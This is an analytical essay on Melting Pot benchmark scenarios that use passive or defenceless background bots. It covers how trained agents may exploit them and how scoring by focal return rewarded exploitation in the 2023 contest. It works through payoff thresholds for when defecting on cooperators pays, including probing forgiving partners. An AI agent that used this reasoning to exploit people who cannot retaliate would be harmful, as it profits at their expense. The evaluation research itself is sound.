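# Do Trained Agents Exploit Co-players That Always Cooperate or Cannot Defend Themselves?

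## What passive bots are and what they test

Melting Pot is a suite of multi-player games for evaluating artificial agents, which DeepMind released in 2021 and extended in 2022. One of its tests puts a single trained agent in a small grid world with seven bots that always cooperate. The eight players pick up green and red resources and meet in pairs. Arriving at a meeting with mostly green resources counts as cooperating, and arriving with mostly red counts as defecting. Defecting earns the player more and leaves the partner with less. The seven bots always go for green, however often the trained agent has defected against them.

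Passive bots do not change their behaviour when another player takes from them or attacks them. Evaluators place them around a trained agent, called the focal agent, to see how it behaves when taking carries no penalty. The focal agent's co-players are called background bots. They follow a fixed policy, which is a rule that chooses a player's next action based on what it has seen so far, and the focal agent did not train with them. A bot that cooperates whatever its partner does is an unconditional cooperator, as are all seven bots here.

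### The Prisoner's Dilemma on a grid

Each meeting is a round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game in which each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, and yet both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022), in *Melting Pot 2.0*, use these payoffs:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | agent 3, partner 3 | agent 0, partner 5 |
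| **Agent defects** | agent 5, partner 0 | agent 1, partner 1 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the four payoffs their usual names: the temptation (5) for defecting alone, the reward (3) for joint cooperation, the punishment (1) for joint defection and the sucker payoff (0) for cooperating alone. The encyclopedia treats them only as a ranking, but in Melting Pot their sizes also matter, because players add them up over an episode (one complete play of the game). An agent that defects on a cooperator earns 2 more than it would by cooperating, and its partner earns 3 less. In the first edition, *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) set the temptation at 4, so the defecting agent earned only 1 more, while its partner still earned 3 less.

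A best response is the strategy that earns a player the most, given what the other players do. In a single meeting the best response is always to defect, which earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Over many meetings it depends on whether the partner reacts. If an agent meets the same unconditional cooperator ten times, constant defection earns it 50 and constant cooperation earns it 30. A grim reciprocator, by contrast, cooperates until a player has defected on it a set number of times, then defects for the rest of the episode. If one defection is enough to trigger this, constant defection earns 5 at the first meeting and 1 at each of the other nine, for a total of 14, while constant cooperation still earns 30.

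On the grid, players can defect to different degrees. Every player starts with one green and one red resource and can collect more. When two players meet, each plays a mixed strategy in which its share of green resources is the probability that it cooperates and its share of red is the probability that it defects. Both then receive their expected payoffs. For example, if an agent collects four red resources, it holds five red and one green. If it then meets a bot with five green and one red, the agent earns about 4.0 and the bot about 0.7. If the agent had collected four green resources instead, each would have earned about 2.8. After the meeting, both players leave the game for 50 steps and return with one resource of each colour.

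The focal agent doesn't know in advance what kind of bots it faces. Agapiou and colleagues note that unconditional defection brings the highest reward among the seven cooperators, but that an agent could only choose it with confidence if it knew that they were cooperators. Seven bots collecting green resources soon use them up, so an agent that sees the green ones disappear can work out that the others are not defecting. But the shortage also makes it hard to cooperate, so an agent that collects red resources may be exploiting its partners or may only be taking what is left.

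### Co-players the agent has never met

Researchers keep the bots out of training for the same reason that they test an image classifier on pictures it has not seen. Agents that train together can adapt so closely to one another that they do well together but badly with others. Leibo and colleagues therefore separate the game world, which they call a substrate, from the players in it. A substrate consists of the map, the objects on it and the rules by which things move. A substrate together with a set of background bots makes a scenario. Researchers may train their agents in the substrate for as long as they like and by any method, but not in the scenario. Google DeepMind counts over 50 substrates and over 256 scenarios in the current suite.

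The focal agent's policy is fixed during the test, so the agent cannot learn through practice to take from the seven cooperators. It can still react to them, because its policy takes account of everything it has seen and done so far in the episode. If it does take from them, it has either carried over a habit from its training partners or responded to something it observed about the bots during play, and it is often hard to tell which.

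Most of the background bots are also trained agents, but their designers gave them a different reward. To get a bot that cooperates, a designer can reward it for picking up green resources and ignore its score in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The designers then watch candidate bots play 10 to 30 episodes with other bots and reject those that do not behave as intended. Agapiou and colleagues describe the seven as bots that strongly prefer cooperation resources, which allows for occasional lapses, so "always cooperates" is a slight simplification.

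In visitor mode, the background bots outnumber the focal agents, as with one agent among seven cooperators. In resident mode, the focal agents are the majority, and another scenario in the same world has seven of them with one cooperator. Visitor mode is more informative for studying exploitation, because when seven focal agents share the world with one bot, most of their reward depends on how they treat one another, and what they take from the bot barely changes the total.

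Leibo and colleagues say that visitor mode is commonly used to test whether a newcomer can observe the conventions of the majority and act accordingly. Unconditional cooperators are an awkward majority for this test, however, because an agent that follows their convention of cooperating scores worse than one that breaks it.

This comes from the way Melting Pot keeps score. The main measure is the focal return, the mean reward of the focal agents, leaving out the background bots. With m focal agents in a scenario,

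focal return = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₘ) / m

where each R is the total reward that one focal agent can expect over an episode. Nothing that the bots earn enters the sum. With one focal agent, m is 1 and the focal return is simply that agent's own reward, so a meeting that pays the agent 5 and the bot 0 counts for more than a meeting that pays both of them 3. The designers do suggest looking at the background return, the mean reward of the bots, as a secondary measure.

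*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) extends this arrangement from agents that learn by trial and error in grid worlds to agents built on language models, which negotiate and act in scenarios written in ordinary prose. It keeps the focal agents, the background players and the two modes, and its background strategies include naive altruism and conditional cooperation. However, Smith and colleagues aimed to choose scenarios in which an agent does well only by finding mutual gains, and their protocol scores an agent by the proportion of players who end up in jointly cooperative strategies. Exploiting a naive altruist should therefore earn an agent nothing. Test designers decide whether to reward exploitation, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing what they chose.

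### How a bot can be vulnerable

In one scenario of the substrate Gift Refinements, the background bots keep giving tokens to a partner who never gives any back. Players collect tokens that are worth 1 each when consumed. A raw token becomes three tokens when a player gives it away, so two players who give tokens back and forth both gain. To exploit the bots, the focal agent only has to find one that has tokens, accept its gifts and consume them, without attacking or deceiving anyone.

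Other bots, called pacifists, never attack, even in retaliation, but otherwise pursue their own reward. Agapiou and colleagues produced such bots for Commons Harvest, a substrate in which players eat apples and can fire a beam that knocks another player out of the game for a time. During training, the designers penalised the bots for each shot, and the bots stopped firing. The pacifists still do not cooperate, because apples grow back only where other apples remain close by, and these bots eat whole patches bare. The designers intend the focal agents to harvest with restraint and to zap pacifists that come too near a patch. So a focal agent that fires at a pacifist may be protecting a common resource, which an evaluator who only counted shots would miss. Taking, as used here, means raising one's own reward at the expense of a partner who has been cooperating, and a bot that eats patches bare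 does not fit that description very well.

An inert bot takes no action, so it cannot defend itself or walk away. In Territory, players earn reward from walls they have painted in their own colour, and two hits from a beam remove a player for good. One scenario puts a focal agent on an open map with eight inert bots. Agapiou and colleagues think an agent that understands the game will claim a very large share of the walls, or all of them if it has already removed its potential competitors. But the bots would never have painted any walls, so painting the walls takes nothing from them, and once the agent has seen that they do not move, shooting them brings it no more walls. At the start of the episode it cannot be sure that they are inert, and a purely self-interested agent might well shoot them as a precaution.

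A single bot can be vulnerable in more than one way. For example, the seven cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperate whatever the other player does and never retaliate, which is probably why they are the clearest test.

### Three questions to keep apart

An evaluator can measure how often the agent takes from passive bots by dividing the number of times it takes by the number of opportunities it had. This rate doesn't show how the agent came to behave that way. For example, an agent that trained among defectors might have learned to collect red resources under all circumstances. It would defect on the seven cooperators at every meeting and earn an excellent focal return without detecting anything about them. "Exploitation" is a fair description of what happens to the bots, but it overstates what the agent is doing.

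*Does the agent take more from passive bots than from responsive partners?* Responsive partners retaliate, withdraw cooperation or defend themselves when another player takes from them. The same Prisoner's Dilemma world has a scenario with seven grim reciprocators in place of the seven cooperators, so researchers can change the partners while keeping the game the same. The imaginary agent that always collects red would defect against both groups equally. An agent that defected freely against the cooperators but hardly at all against the reciprocators would be more selective, which is more worrying when considering how it would treat people who cannot retaliate.

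An agent cannot easily produce a difference of this kind, because both groups cooperate until somebody defects on them. The agent can find out which group it has met only by defecting or by watching another player defect. If the partner retaliates after one defection, the agent loses that partner's cooperation for the rest of the episode. Agapiou and colleagues consider it wiser in practice to cooperate with an unknown partner than to test whether it is exploitable. An agent that defects on neither group may therefore have a settled habit of cooperating, or it may only be avoiding a bad gamble.

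*Does the agent harm passive bots when it gains nothing by it?* Self-interest doesn't explain unprofitable harm, where an agent hurts its partner without raising its own reward. Boat Race, another Melting Pot substrate, has a clear example. Two players must row a boat together to reach the apples on the far bank, and each can either paddle or flail. If both paddle, the boat moves one place every three steps. If either flails, the boat has only a 10% chance of moving at each step, and a partner who has been paddling loses 0.5 in reward. A focal agent that flails beside a bot that always paddles therefore arrives later and earns less on average, and it greatly reduces the bot's reward.

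A perfectly self-interested agent would always defect against the seven cooperators once it had identified them, and it would never flail beside a paddling bot. An agent that does flail might be spiteful, or it might simply never have learned to coordinate in training. Paddling is rewarded only when the partner paddles too, so an agent that hadn't learned to coordinate would flail with anyone.

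## Which passive bots the suites contain, and why some are left out

The paddlers in Boat Race and the seven cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma belong to a fairly long list. Agapiou and colleagues put passive bots into more than ten of Melting Pot 2.0's games. They wrote a short note on each scenario, describing the bots and usually explaining how a focal agent can score well. These are the main kinds:

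| Game | Passive bots | What the designers say about them |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Unconditional cooperators: seven with one focal agent, one with seven, or a single partner in a two-player version | Defecting earns the most, but the focal agent cannot know in advance that its partners always cooperate |
| Coins | One partner that picks up only coins of its own colour | The focal agent earns the most by ignoring colour |
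| Externality Mushrooms | Cooperators that prefer mushrooms whose reward everyone shares: four with one focal agent, or two with three | The focal agent should eat the mushrooms that reward only the eater, when it can find them |
| Chicken | Doves, which always yield: seven with one focal agent, three with five, or a single partner | The focal agent can score high by playing hawk |
| Clean Up | Four altruists that clean a river and seldom eat, with three focal agents | The focal agents should recognise that they need not clean |
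| Gift Refinements | Givers, surrounding one focal agent or alone among five | The focal agent should accept gifts and has no need to return them |
| Commons Harvest | Pacifists that eat apple patches bare | The focal agents should keep them away from the apples |
| Territory | Inert bots: four or eight with one focal agent, or one among several | Do the focal agents notice the opportunity, and does it upset the peace among them? |
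| Collaborative Cooking | An inert partner | The focal agent should realise that no help is coming and do all the work |

Most of these notes are advice on scoring. The designers explain the research aim of only some scenarios, most fully for those in Territory and Clean Up. For many others, the only published reason is the general aim of covering as diverse a set of incentives as possible.

### Cooperators, doves, cleaners and givers

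In Coins, two players walk around a room picking up coins. A player gains 1 for each coin it takes, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. The cooperative bot leaves its partner's coins alone, even when the partner takes the bot's coins. Another Coins scenario pairs the focal agent with either a pure cooperator or a pure defector. The best response to both is to take coins of either colour, so an agent can do as well as possible without finding out which one it has met.

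Chicken is more demanding in this respect. A hawk does well against a dove, but two hawks earn nothing, so an agent does best by playing hawk against a dove and dove against a hawk. Some scenarios contain both kinds of bot or draw the partner at random, and the designers expect the focal agent to find out which kind it is facing.

In Externality Mushrooms, a red mushroom gives a reward of 1 to the player who eats it. A green one gives 2, divided equally among all the players, and the eater cannot move for a few steps while digesting it. If everyone eats only red mushrooms, the supply runs out because too few grow back. The cooperative bots eat enough green ones to prevent this, so a focal agent can eat only red ones. Agapiou and colleagues state that this lets the focal agent "exploit the background cooperators", and that it may earn more reward than they do.

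The designers describe the altruists in Clean Up quite differently. In this game, apples grow only while somebody keeps a nearby river clean, and cleaning earns no reward. The four altruists spend much of their time cleaning and do not react if the three focal agents never help. Because these bots rarely eat, the designers argue that the focal agents can maximise everyone's combined reward only by eating the apples themselves. A focal population that cleaned the river would waste its effort and score worse. Eating the apples is hard to describe as taking from the altruists, since most of the apples that the focal agents left would go uneaten.

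In Clean Up, bots can also end up passive without being designed that way. One scenario has five reciprocators that clean only while enough other players are cleaning. Once they start, they count one another's cleaning and keep going. The designers point out that the focal agents can then free-ride safely, although any one of these bots alone would have stopped.

The givers in Gift Refinements are the most generous bots in the suite. In one version, they give away even the tokens they received as gifts and consume only fully refined tokens. A harder scenario places one giver among four bots that never give, so the focal agent must find it.

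Some unconditional cooperators are not worth exploiting. In Stag Hunt, some bots always hunt stag, which pays off only if their partner does too. A focal agent that hunts hare instead leaves its partner with nothing and earns half what it could have, so the designers advise it to join in. Coop Mining has similar bots that mine only gold, which takes two players to extract. These bots are as defenceless as the seven in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but a self-interested agent has no reason to defect against them.

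Bots that always play rock in a version of rock-paper-scissors are at the other extreme. They are passive, and an agent beats them by always playing paper, but the game is purely competitive, so beating them doesn't take advantage of anyone's cooperation.

### Pacifists and inert bots

The designers use pacifist bots, which never fire at others, to make a task easier. On the open map of Commons Harvest, two scenarios each put five focal agents with two bots that overharvest. In one, the bots are quick to fire and good at evading shots. In the other, the bots are pacifists, and Agapiou and colleagues expect the focal agents to drive them off more easily. On the closed map, focal agents start inside single-entrance rooms full of apples, and the designers say pacifists are relatively easy to block if the agents notice them coming.

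A researcher can therefore use the pair of scenarios on the open map as a controlled comparison. If a population fails against the aggressive bots but succeeds against the pacifists, it probably struggles with fighting rather than with restraint. The designers do not describe the pair this way, and they do not suggest that an agent ought to spare a player who never shoots. To test whether agents do so, a researcher would want a pacifist that also harvests with restraint, and none of the Commons Harvest scenarios has one.

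The inert bots in Territory have the most carefully explained purpose in the suite. In the resident-mode scenarios, one player does nothing. The focal agents can easily shoot it, which leaves them one fewer player to share the walls with. Agapiou and colleagues call this a windfall and worry that it could lead to conflict. On the map called Rooms, each player starts in its own room, and they can easily divide the territory peacefully if everyone stays put. Whoever takes over the inert bot's room may then hold more than it can defend. That could tempt a neighbour to invade, which would leave the neighbour's own room unguarded and could set off further invasions. The designers want to know whether a population that has learned to keep the peace can cope with this disturbance.

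A good score in this scenario is ambiguous, however, because the agents may have handled the opportunity well or may never have noticed that one of their neighbours was doing nothing. The designers therefore added a companion scenario in which inert bots surround a single focal agent, which can take almost the whole map unopposed. If a population does well with one inert bot but poorly when surrounded by them, the designers conclude that it probably just failed to respond to the opportunity. An evaluator who looks only at the average score would miss this, because the two scenarios are informative only together.

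In Collaborative Cooking, the focal agent has nothing to take from an inert bot. Two cooks normally divide up the steps of a recipe, but the inert bot never moves, so the focal agent must do everything. On one cramped map, the bot also blocks a supply that the focal agent could otherwise use. Five of the seven kitchens have a scenario with an inert bot. The map called Forced probably lacks one because neither player can serve a dish alone there, so an inert partner would make the task impossible. The designers do not explain this omission or the other one.

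### How the designers make the bots

Leibo and colleagues mostly trained neural networks to act as the bots, because they wanted to produce many scenarios with little human labour, although a short hand-written program could also make a bot that always gives. The networks' weights stay fixed throughout the test.

The designers steer this training with pseudorewards, which are rewards that are not part of the game itself. The game software records events, such as one player shooting another or eating an apple, including who was involved and where. The designers can attach a reward or a penalty to any of these events. Givers received extra reward for giving and paddlers for paddling, while pacifists were penalized for using the beam. Focal agents have a harder problem because they must learn from the image on their screen and their own final reward.

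A pseudoreward can also produce behaviour that looks more principled than it is. One map of Commons Harvest requires two players to guard a shared room from opposite ends and trust each other not to overharvest. Leibo and colleagues knew that the agents of the time had great difficulty learning this, so they penalised their bots for crossing an invisible line down the middle of the room. Each bot learned to stay on its own side and look after its half. A partner who understood trust could cooperate with these bots, although the designers say the bots do not truly understand it.

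For more complicated behaviour the designers use a method that they call Puppet. They first train one network to pursue several goals, such as cleaning the river or eating apples. During this training the current goal switches at random intervals, and the network earns reward for following whichever goal is active. Its choice of action is a weighted mixture of several simpler policies:

π(a | x) = α₁(e) π₁(a | x) + α₂(e) π₂(a | x) + …

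Here x is what the bot has observed, a is a possible action and e is a numerical code for the current goal. Each π is one of the simpler policies, and the weights α depend on the goal and add up to 1. The network learns how to match policies to goals. The designers then write a short script of rules of the form "if this event happens, switch to that goal". They used this method to make a Clean Up bot that cleans only if other players are cleaning.

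Reciprocators need a script because they must change what they do when a partner defects. A passive bot needs either no script or one that never changes the goal. A bot that an agent can exploit indefinitely may therefore differ from one that retaliates by only a few lines of code on top of the same kind of network, which makes the two easier to compare.

Bots also have to behave as intended with unfamiliar co-players. A cooperator trained only among other cooperators might behave oddly when another agent defected on it, so Leibo and colleagues trained the bots alongside others that were likely to resemble future focal agents. They usually left these training partners out of the finished scenario. Any trained bot may still lapse occasionally, and only the inert bots, which need no training, are certain to behave exactly as described. Before counting a defection against a trained bot as exploitation,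 an evaluator should check that the bot was cooperating at the time.

### What changed between 2021 and 2022

The first edition of Melting Pot had fewer passive bots. It had cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma, doves in Chicken and altruists in Clean Up. The suite did not yet include Coins, Gift Refinements or Externality Mushrooms. Commons Harvest had no pacifists, and the open map of Territory had no inert bots. Leibo and colleagues do not say why. The second edition had more than three times as many scenarios, so the missing bots may just not have been built yet.

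The designers also changed how they wrote about exploitation. In 2021, Leibo and colleagues wrote of an agent visiting seven unconditional cooperators: "The objective of a rational focal visitor is to exploit them". A year later, the note by Agapiou and colleagues added the caveat that the agent would first have to know what its partners are.

Other notes on the same game changed in the same direction. For a 2021 scenario with six focal agents and two cooperators, the designers advised identifying the cooperators and defecting only on them. The 2022 equivalent has seven focal agents and one cooperator, and the designers say only that most of the focal agents' reward will depend on how well they cooperate with one another. Against grim reciprocators, the 2021 advice was to cooperate until shortly before the end and then defect, when the bots no longer had time to retaliate. This was possible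 because every episode lasted exactly 1,000 steps. In 2022 the designers made the ending uncertain by giving each episode, after 1,000 steps, a 10% chance of stopping at the end of every further 100 steps. They now recommend cooperating and do not mention late defection, but they do not say whether the new rule was meant to prevent it.

The rest of the 2022 report does not support reading all this as a change of view about exploiting defenceless co-players. Agapiou and colleagues recommend defecting on the cooperator in Coins without mentioning what the focal agent could know, although Coins also has reciprocators that would punish defection. In Chicken, they say that an agent facing bots that forgive one offence can play hawk on each of them once, but they advise against trying the same with such bots in the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma.

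Some of this unevenness is probably accidental. According to the note on finding the lone giver in Gift Refinements, the focal agent should look for a player who is mining gold. That only makes sense in Coop Mining, so somebody evidently copied the text from that game. It would be unwise to conclude much from the exact wording of any single note.

The revised note on the Prisoner's Dilemma shows only that the designers came to think an agent could not reasonably count on its partners being exploitable. They did not say that exploiting such partners would be wrong, and they did not lower the score of an agent that does it. In the same edition, they raised the payoff for defecting on a cooperator.

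### The case for including passive bots

The designers' most clearly stated reason for including passive bots is that they show whether an agent pays attention to its situation. An agent with a fixed routine will keep cleaning a clean river, or defend a small patch of wall even when no other player is competing for walls. This argument is strong for Clean Up and Territory but weaker for Coins, where an agent gains from defecting whether or not it notices anything about its partner.

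The windfall argument, the other one the designers make explicitly, is about how the focal agents treat one another. It would apply even if we didn't care how the agents treat the inert bot.

Two further reasons follow from how the suite works, though the scenario notes don't state them. In the eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma, the other visitor-mode scenarios all use grim reciprocators, and the designers expect a cooperative population to do well against them. Without the seven cooperators, an agent that always cooperated would lose little or nothing by never checking whether its partners would retaliate.

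Passive bots also make harm easier to measure. Agapiou and colleagues suggest that an agent's effect on the background bots may indicate its effect on people, and that a drop in the bots' reward could expose side effects that the focal agents do not suffer. Such a drop is hard to interpret with reciprocators, because some of it comes from the bots defecting on one another after being provoked. Unconditional cooperators never defect, so if they earn less with one focal agent than with another, the most likely explanation is the focal agents' own behaviour.

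### The case against, and the 2023 contest

Melting Pot ranks agents by focal return, which leaves out whatever the bots lose. This omission matters most when people compete for the top score, as they did in 2023. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition that drew more than 100 teams and whose stated aim was to promote cooperative intelligence. The paper defines this roughly as the ability to achieve one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare, which it measures as the combined reward of all players, including the bots.

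The contest used four games: the eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma, Clean Up, Territory: Rooms and Allelopathic Harvest, in which players with different tastes decide which colour of berry to plant. During development, entrants could practise on 22 scenarios. Five of these contain the vulnerable bots discussed here:

- Prisoner's Dilemma: one focal agent visiting seven unconditional cooperators, and seven focal agents visited by one
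- Clean Up: three focal agents visiting four altruists
- Territory: Rooms: one focal agent visiting eight inert bots, and eight focal agents visited by one

One could add two Clean Up scenarios in which the bots alternate between cleaning and eating on a fixed schedule, whatever anyone else does. The final ranking was based on 51 other scenarios that the entrants had not seen. Trivedi and colleagues do not describe these individually, but say they drew them from the same distribution as the 22, so some very likely had passive bots too.

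Doves, givers, pacifists and the cooperators in Coins and Externality Mushrooms were not in the contest because their games were not among the four it used. The organisers say they wanted a diverse, solvable set of games that called for effective cooperation. They do not explain why they left out any particular game, and nothing suggests they were trying to avoid vulnerable bots.

The organisers do say that they restricted the contest to scenarios in which an agent can achieve its goals while promoting social welfare. The seven cooperators meet this condition only loosely. An agent can do reasonably well by cooperating with them, but it does better by defecting, which lowers the pair's combined reward from 6 to 5. The rules therefore gave entrants a reason to defect, which is the opposite of what the organisers hoped to encourage.

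The entrants could read the code of every bot in the 22 practice scenarios and choose a policy that did well on average, so they also did not face the uncertainty that Agapiou and colleagues had stressed a year earlier. The winning entry used hand-written rules. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, these rules sent the agent to red resources whenever it could see any, much like the imaginary agent that always collects red.

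Teams with a high focal return often left the background bots badly off. The organisers, Trivedi and colleagues, concluded that using several measures of social welfare would have done more to prevent antisocial behaviour. They also regretted not ranking the teams game by game and thought more varied scenarios would help, but they did not propose removing the passive bots.

That seems right, since the objection is to the score. Removing the cooperators from the contest would have removed one reward for exploitation, but also one of the few chances to observe it. The conflict also doesn't arise with every passive bot. In Clean Up, the focal agents raise the combined reward by eating while the altruists clean. Even in Chicken, a hawk and a dove together earn 7, while two doves earn 6. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Coins, though, the agent gains less than its partner loses. An organiser who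 must publish a single ranking could score those games on combined reward and keep the bots.

### Concordia

Trivedi and colleagues announced a successor contest for agents built on language models, with many of the same organisers, and said they would apply what they had learned. They based the contest on Concordia, the suite whose background players include naive altruists.

Concordia, which tests language models, still includes vulnerable co-players, but judging by the scoring that Smith and colleagues describe, it no longer directly rewards exploiting them. The experience of 2023 may have contributed to this change, though this is an inference from the order of events. The altruists are also less predictable than the bots on the grid. Because they negotiate in ordinary language, they can complain or grow wary after someone cheats them, unless their designers prevent it. An evaluator would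 have to read the transcripts to find out whether a naive altruist was passive. Concordia is also only one suite, so its design doesn't show what the designers of other language-model tests have done.

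## Calculating what a self-interested agent would take

A defection rate is hard to interpret on its own, so before calling an agent exploitative, an evaluator should work out what a purely self-interested agent would have done with the same information. Suppose a trained agent defects in 80% of its meetings with unconditional cooperators. A self-interested agent that recognised these partners would defect every time, so by that standard the trained agent is passing up some reward. But if the self-interested agent believed its partners were grim reciprocators, who defect permanently once a partner defects on them, it would hardly defect at all.

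### Fifty rounds with one partner

In the two-player version of Melting Pot's Prisoner's Dilemma, Agapiou and colleagues expect trained agents to meet more than 50 times in an episode. For simplicity, this calculation uses a game of exactly 50 rounds in which each player either cooperates or defects outright. Against an unconditional cooperator, each defection raises the agent's payoff by 2 and lowers the bot's by 3. An agent that defects throughout earns 250 instead of 150, and the bot earns nothing instead of 150. Against a grim reciprocator that retaliates after a single defection, the same agent earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 49, for a total of 54.

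The two bots behave identically until somebody defects. Let p be the probability, in the agent's view, that its partner is an unconditional cooperator, and suppose the only other possibility is a one-strike grim reciprocator. Both bots are certain to cooperate with a partner who has always cooperated. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the agent's probability after any number of friendly rounds is

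p × 1 / (p × 1 + (1 − p) × 1) = p

After 40 rounds of mutual cooperation, the agent knows no more about how its partner would respond to a defection than it did at the start. The way real bots move around the map may hint at which kind they are, but an agent that has met neither kind before wouldn't know which habits belong to which kind.

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) studies players who can read one another's strategies, and counts a strategy as exploited when it shares with a player who takes from it. A player who always takes can profit only from players who share with it anyway. An agent that could read its partner's program could identify such players directly, but in Melting Pot it has to find them by trial and error.

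Whether a trial is worthwhile depends on p:

- Defecting throughout earns 250p + 54(1 − p) on average.
- Cooperating throughout earns 150.

The two are equal when p is 96/196, or about 0.49. Above that, a self-interested agent should defect from the first round.

Defecting once as a test would not help the agent decide how to continue, because its best reply is to keep defecting whether the partner retaliates or keeps cooperating. A one-strike reciprocator never cooperates again after a defection, so the agent gains nothing by returning to cooperation. An agent testing this partner would therefore take the same 50 actions as an agent exploiting it.

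The threshold is sensitive to the payoffs. It would be about 0.66 with the first edition's temptation of 4 and the other payoffs unchanged. The designers raised the temptation to 5, which made defection a reasonable gamble for an agent with much less confidence in its partner's patience.

### What the agent thinks it might be facing

*On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) discusses a similar threshold, sizeBAD, which Dal Bó and Fréchette introduced in 2011. If the partner is either a grim reciprocator or a player who always defects, sizeBAD is the probability of a reciprocator at which starting with cooperation yields the same expected payoff as always defecting.

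In the 50-round game, a self-interested agent should start by cooperating if there is more than about a 1% chance that its partner is a reciprocator. An agent that cooperates first and retaliates if necessary earns 150 points against a reciprocator and 49 against a defector, while one that always defects earns 54 and 50. Starting with cooperation therefore loses only one point against a defector.

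This makes self-protection a weak justification for defecting from the start of a long game. If an agent that does so is calculating, it probably expects its partner to put up with being exploited. But it may just have learned to defect during training.

An agent loses very little, however, by testing a forgiving partner. A tit-for-tat bot copies its partner's previous move. If the agent defects in the first round and cooperates in the second, it earns 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and 3, a loss of 1 point, and cooperation resumes. If the partner cooperates unconditionally, it will also cooperate in the second round, and the agent can then defect for the remaining 48 rounds and earn 98 points more than it would by always cooperating. When tit-for-tat is the only alternative, the test raises the agent's expected score as long as p is above about 0.01.

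A selfish agent that expects co-players to retaliate but later forgive would test almost everyone, while one that expects them to retaliate forever would be much more careful. An evaluator who doesn't know what each agent expects can't say which is behaving more selfishly.

A test can also mislead the agent, because one unpunished defection rules out only the least tolerant partners. A two-strikes reciprocator ignores the first defection but stops cooperating after the second, so an agent that defects again loses its cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Prisoner's Dilemma* lists a more lenient strategy, Tit for Two Tats, which cooperates unless its partner has defected twice in a row. An agent that alternates between defecting and cooperating earns an average of 4 a round against this strategy and never triggers retaliation.

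Some agents make these comparisons explicitly. The agents in Carmel and Markovitch's *Exploration and Adaptation in Multiagent Systems* (1997) learned models of their rivals and explored the rivals' behaviour to exploit it later. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, exploration could improve an agent's performance significantly. *How to explore your opponent's strategy (almost) optimally* (1998), by the same researchers, describes an agent that keeps a probability distribution over several models of its opponent and values each action by its long-run contribution to expected reward. The calculations above do the same with only two models. Most trained agents in Melting Pot have no explicit p, so an evaluator can only ask which values of p would explain their behaviour.

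### Seven partners instead of one

How much the agent stands to lose by testing a partner changes again in the eight-player game. Suppose the agent believes that its seven partners are all the same kind of bot and that it will meet each of them seven times. It can defect on one and wait to see how that bot responds, while cooperating with the other six.

If the bot is a one-strike reciprocator, the agent gains 2 at the first meeting and loses 2 at each of the next six, for a net loss of 10. If the bot doesn't retaliate, the agent can start defecting on everyone and gain up to 98. With these payoffs, the test is worthwhile when p is above roughly 0.1.

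But once somebody has defected on one of Melting Pot's reciprocators, that reciprocator defects on everyone it meets, which provokes the other reciprocators in turn. A single test could eventually lead all seven to defect on the agent and on one another. The faster defection spreads, the closer the threshold gets to the 0.49 of the two-player game.

### The last round and the agent's patience

If the agent knows which round is the last, it can defect then without retaliation. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) gives the general calculation for a game of H rounds. A player who first defects on a grim partner in round t gains T − R in that round, then loses R − P in each of the H − t rounds of punishment that follow. T is the payoff for defecting on a cooperator, R the payoff for joint cooperation and P the payoff for joint defection. In Melting Pot, T − R and R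 − P are both 2. In a 50-round game, a first defection in round 50 gains 2, one in round 49 breaks even, and one in round 1 loses 96.

So an agent that knows the length of the game can earn 152 from either kind of bot by cooperating for 49 rounds and defecting in the last. Defecting from the start beats this only if p is above exactly 0.5. If the agent first defects with n rounds left, counting the current one, it can expect to earn

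152 + (n − 1)(4p − 2)

When p is above 0.5, the agent should make n as large as possible, and when p is below 0.5, it should wait until the last round to defect. At exactly 0.5, the timing makes no difference. At any other value, a middle course, such as cooperating for 30 rounds and then defecting for 20, earns less reward than the better of the two extremes, so an agent that takes one has either revised its beliefs about its partner or isn't maximising its reward.

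An agent that can't keep track of time can't wait until the last round to defect. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* covers a similar case, in which a player follows the grim strategy with the same probability in every round. With Melting Pot's payoffs, that player does best against a grim partner by always following the strategy, as long as the game has at least three rounds. In a 50-round game, defecting for the first time in a randomly chosen round lowers the player's payoff by 47 on average.

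Melting Pot's uncertain ending has much the same effect. Suppose that after step 1,000 the players meet only once every 100 steps, just before the episode may stop. The agent gains 2 now by defecting on a grim reciprocator. But the game has a 90% chance of continuing, and if it does, the agent can expect ten more meetings at which it earns 1 instead of 3, so its expected future loss is 18.

These calculations assume that later rewards are worth as much to the agent as immediate ones. *A Predictive Strategy for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2020) describes a program called PREDICTOR, which models its opponent and estimates the payoff of each possible sequence of moves. In one example, it calculates payoffs over two turns and chooses to cooperate first and then defect. If it had calculated payoffs for only the current turn, it would have defected immediately.

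The baseline agents in Melting Pot 2.0 are also somewhat short-sighted, because Agapiou and colleagues trained all of them with a discount rate of 0.99. A reward therefore loses 1% of its value for every step the agent must wait for it. In the two-player game, 50 meetings in 1,000 steps would be 20 steps apart, so a reward at the next meeting counts for about 82% of an immediate one. Ignoring the chance that the episode ends, this discounting lowers the threshold for defecting from about 0.49 to about 0.39.

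In the eight-player game, players wait longer between meetings. If they need another 20 steps after their 50-step absence to collect resources and find a partner, a reward at the next meeting is worth slightly less than half of an immediate one. A gain of 2 now then just outweighs a loss of 2 at every later meeting. An agent that learned to discount future rewards at exactly this rate would defect even on a partner it knew to be a grim reciprocator, so its defections on unconditional cooperators wouldn't show that it had noticed anything about them.

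The focal return, however, counts every reward equally, no matter when it arrives, so it would be sensible to calculate the selfish benchmark both with and without the discount.

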